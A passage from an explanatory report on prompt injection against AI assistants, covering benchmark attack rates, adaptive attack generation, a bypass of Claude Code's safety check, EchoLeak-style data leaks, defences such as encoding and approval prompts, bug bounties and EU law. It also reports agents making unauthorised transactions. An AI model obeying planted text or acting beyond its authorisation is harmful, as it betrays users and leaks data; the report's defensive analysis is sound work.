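| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 2.0% |

Models are quickly getting better at resisting planted content, but some resist it much better than others. On OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Sol fails about 14 times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The company that builds an application chooses the model, often partly on price, and its customers may never know which one they are using.

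The Gray Swan column isn't a safe basis for ranking the two companies, because they may have used different selections of attacks and different safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra with some safeguards switched on, using 1,810 attacks from the first months of 2026.

A model may also improve against one set of attacks and get worse against another, so a good benchmark score does not rule out a decline elsewhere. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. However, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Simula's researchers complained that the system card disclosed this decline quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on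 the external benchmark.

The main limitation of these tests for studying content manipulation is how they define a successful attack. Gray Swan's attacks try to make an agent steal or destroy data, take over a system or spend money. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a similar test, in which a user mentions something private, such as a passport number, and later asks for a summary of an email. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the private detail to the attacker. None of these rates measures how often a hidden passage could get a chatbot to call one kettle the safest on sale. A model might learn to refuse the theft, which is plainly against the user's wishes, but still make the planted recommendation.

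### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

Defences tested only on a fixed list of attacks tend to look stronger than they are. The developer may have trained the model on similar attacks, and the test leaves out attackers who reword an attack after the model refuses it.

Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a test of the automatic safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An outside company commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. A security researcher then designed an attack specifically for Claude Code, which worked in most of a small number of attempts. The 720 runs without a successful attack are good evidence about those 72 scenarios, but very little evidence about others.

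Google tries to avoid this problem with software that adapts its attacks. In one method, a second model writes an attack and revises the wording based on how close it came to succeeding. Another adds random pieces of text and keeps those that bring the attack closer to success. Both rely on probabilities that most outsiders can't see, so they may be stronger than a typical real attack. A third method uses only the assistant's replies, which are all an ordinary attacker can see.

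Google also has a model write variations on every new attack it learns about. Google trains its filters on some of the variations and tests them on the rest, Gavish explains. This checks whether a filter has learned more than the exact wording of its examples, but a variation on a known attack is easier to anticipate than a new kind of attack. Neither of Google's two accounts includes success rates, so outsiders can't judge how well the filters work.

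### How small rates add up

A low success rate per page can become a high one for someone who reads many hostile pages. If each page succeeds with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance that at least one of n pages succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% success rate and 20 hostile pages:

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18, or about 18%

A filter that cuts the success rate tenfold, to 0.1%, leaves:

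1 − 0.999²⁰ = 0.02, or about 2%

This is a large improvement, but an attacker can cancel it by publishing ten times as many pages. With 200 hostile pages, the chance is back to about 18%.

At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, someone reading pages at random would meet about 20 with planted instructions in every 2.5 million. The calculation matters more for a subject that somebody is targeting, or for an assistant that reads a company's email all day.

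Real attempts aren't independent either. VentureBeat reports on tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic published in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Attacks probably succeeded quickly on some tasks and almost never on others. With safeguards, at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded 57.1% of the time. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

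This means the formula overstates the risk to one user who meets many similar attacks. But it also means wording that works once is likely to work again, and an attacker can then use it on everyone with the same assistant.

People disagree about whether a defence that works 99% of the time is good enough. Willison (2025) argues that it isn't, because an attacker can keep trying, and a database that stopped only 99% of attacks would be unsafe for the same reason. He contrasts this with the standard remedy for SQL injection, which works every time when programmers apply it correctly. If they make a mistake, fixing it restores complete protection.

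That argument is strong for an assistant that can make payments or read private files, where one failure may be serious. It is weaker for a chatbot that can only recommend products, because a filter that prevents 99 out of 100 bad recommendations gives customers most of the protection they need.

### Rules that hold whatever the model writes

The remedies for browser attacks resemble the remedy for SQL injection. The application builder applies them, and they don't depend on the model behaving well. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider this kind of protection the most important for that reason.

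The first is to encode every answer. OWASP recommends matching the encoding to the destination, because characters that are harmless in a web page can be dangerous in a database command. The application also has to encode each piece of the answer as it arrives, which Microsoft's Copilot failed to do in 2026.

A content security policy is a second barrier if the encoding fails, because it can also restrict which scripts the browser runs. To prevent another EchoLeak, it has to exclude both unknown servers and services that fetch any address on request.

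Google says that Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses, so EchoLeak's method of leaking data through an image can't work there. This also means that answers can't include pictures from the web. Applications can still run code for users, such as a small game, if they run it at a separate web address with no access to the user's account.

Links are harder to control, because people want to follow them and a content security policy doesn't normally stop a click. Gemini removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious and notifies the user. This helps against known scam sites but may miss new ones.

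Fixed rules can limit an agent's actions too. Google's system can require a user's approval before a risky step and restrict which tools an agent may use in sequence. Gavish points out that engineers can change such rules quickly when they learn of a new attack, but retraining a filter takes longer.

David C passes on a suggestion that when a model reads something from another person, its permissions should drop to that person's. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email would then lose access to the company's files, since the stranger has no access to them. This would have stopped EchoLeak at an early stage. But it would also stop the assistant from using those files to help an employee answer a customer's email, which is the sort of task companies buy it for.

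Asking the user to approve an action is less disruptive. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to pause for approval, and tested them on office tasks with ambiguous instructions. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. These tasks mostly test for carelessness, so they don't show how well the policy would work against planted text. The policy is also only an instruction to the model, whereas software that blocks every payment until the user presses a button would be a fixed rule. However, people who see such requests all day may start approving them without reading.

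### Checking generated code

Programmers who use a model's code, or their employers, have to check it. Scanning software can find many known flaws, whether an attacker planted them or the model made an ordinary mistake. Scanning takes time and raises false alarms, and attackers can disguise flaws to get past it, as CodeBreaker did. The scan should cover the code that goes into the project, because Ryu and colleagues' malicious extension changed the code as it was copied from the screen to the clipboard.

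OWASP also advises checking suggested packages. Allowing only approved packages is safer than checking that a package exists, but developers then have to wait for someone to approve each new one.

Some applications let a model write database commands while customers are using the application. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian explain that keeping the customer's words separate isn't enough here, because the model writes the whole command. They recommend giving the application a read-only database account that can use only certain tables. If the kettle shop's chatbot can read only the product table, a malicious command can't delete an order or reveal a customer's address.

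A general-purpose security product may not cover these cases. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reviewed the checks in one popular framework, Guardrails AI, and found that most didn't directly apply to the attacks they studied. The exception was a check on database commands.

### Why a false claim gets through

Suppose two sellers each write, "The lid locks automatically when the water boils," but only one is telling the truth. Software that examines only that sentence must treat both sellers the same way.

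A fixed rule checks for specific features, such as a character that could start a script, an address outside an approved list or text the same colour as its background. Neither sentence has any of these. A learned filter compares the text with past attacks, most of which give the model an order or ask for something unusual, and the false sentence does neither. A filter trained to flag sales language would also flag honest enthusiasm, and it would still miss false claims written in a calm tone.

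Telling the sentences apart takes outside evidence, such as a laboratory test or a list of recalled products. Alber and colleagues' software could look up medical claims in a database, but a company running a shop's chatbot would have to pay someone to test the kettles. Singh and colleagues list hostile instructions in ordinary language as an unsolved problem in web security, and a false statement that contains no instruction is even harder for software to detect.

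### Who accepts responsibility

Developers accept that they must make their models resist planted instructions, and they report progress in their system cards. But TechRepublic notes that the published percentages come from the developers' test environments and don't measure the chance of a breach in real use. Each company that builds on a model has to work out its own risk, which depends on what its application reads and can do.

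OWASP makes the application builder responsible for handling the model's answers safely, and recommends trusting the model no more than any other user. David C adds that security teams and risk owners must understand that some risk will remain, whatever product they buy.

This division works for a large company with its own engineers. The kettle shop probably installed a plug-in and can't change how the plug-in displays answers. The plug-in's maker can, and one fix could protect thousands of shops, as Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak protected all its customers. Where several companies could prevent an attack, it makes sense to expect the most from the one whose fix would reach the most people.

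Publishers have a less settled role. A shop or forum can remove fake reviews and ban hidden text, but it can't control which AI systems read its pages. Some site owners, such as Bailey, defend planted instructions as a protest against copying without consent, but courts in Connecticut and Brazil have penalised people for planting such text.

### What bug bounties pay for

Bug bounties reward outsiders who report a flaw privately. Google uses the reports to fix individual flaws and to improve its defences. According to Gavish, its staff reproduce each new attack, check whether they have seen it before, and assign it to a team. The company also invites researchers to attack features before it releases them.

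The programmes more readily accept reports of flaws that cause a definite security breach than reports of misleading answers. Under rules introduced in October 2025, Google's AI programme pays for reports of attacks that take unauthorised actions or leak private data. It also covers hidden, lasting changes to another user's AI context, which could include a planted memory. It excludes jailbreaks and other complaints about the content of an answer, and asks people to report those through the product. Mozilla's 0DIN is unusual in having a category for content manipulation.

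Bug bounties suit browser flaws because the company can reproduce the flaw, fix it and check that the attack no longer works. It is harder to decide when a company has fixed a biased recommendation. Retraining might reduce the attack's success rate from 40% to 2%, but a slightly different wording might raise it again. The reward for finding that wording depends on whether the company counts it as a new flaw or another example of the old one.

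### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places its most relevant security duty on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps judges interpret the law. Article 15 requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. A hiring tool would therefore need protection against white text in a CV. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most such systems, but the EU has moved to postpone that date.

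Article 15 requires measures suited to the circumstances but sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so providers and regulators could disagree about whether 2% is acceptable. A shop's chatbot wouldn't normally count as high-risk, so this duty wouldn't apply to it.

Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks, reduce serious risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers. These duties may lead to models that resist planted instructions better, but they don't oblige anyone to keep paid praise for a product out of an answer.

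The Act also bans some AI systems that use deliberately deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. The ban covers those who supply or use the system, so it would be hard to apply to a seller who merely publishes a page for someone else's chatbot to read.

Consumer law is better suited to dealing with the seller. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses to mislead consumers in ways that could change what they buy. It expressly bans fake customer reviews, paid articles that don't reveal the payment, and sellers posing as consumers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices generally, and a rule that took effect in October 2024 lets it seek fines from businesses that knowingly buy or sell fake reviews.

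These laws assume that a person reads the deceptive message. Only the model reads hidden text, so a regulator would have to argue that the seller deceived the customer through the chatbot's answer. That argument seems reasonable, since the seller wrote the text to change what customers read and buy. Visible fake reviews don't raise this difficulty, because publishing them is already illegal.

The shop may also have duties. Under the EU directive, a business that presents reviews as coming from real customers must take reasonable steps to check that they do. If the shop takes money to have its chatbot favour certain kettles, it would generally have to disclose that. It is in a much better position if a seller tricked its chatbot without its knowledge, though it would be harder to claim it didn't know after customers had complained.

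Any of these cases would need evidence of what the chatbot read. David C suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, because attackers usually need several tries and their failed attempts can reveal them. An investigator could use the same records to find out which seller's text was in the input when a customer asked about kettles. The records would also contain any personal details customers had given the chatbot, so the shop would have to protect that data and decide how long to keep it.
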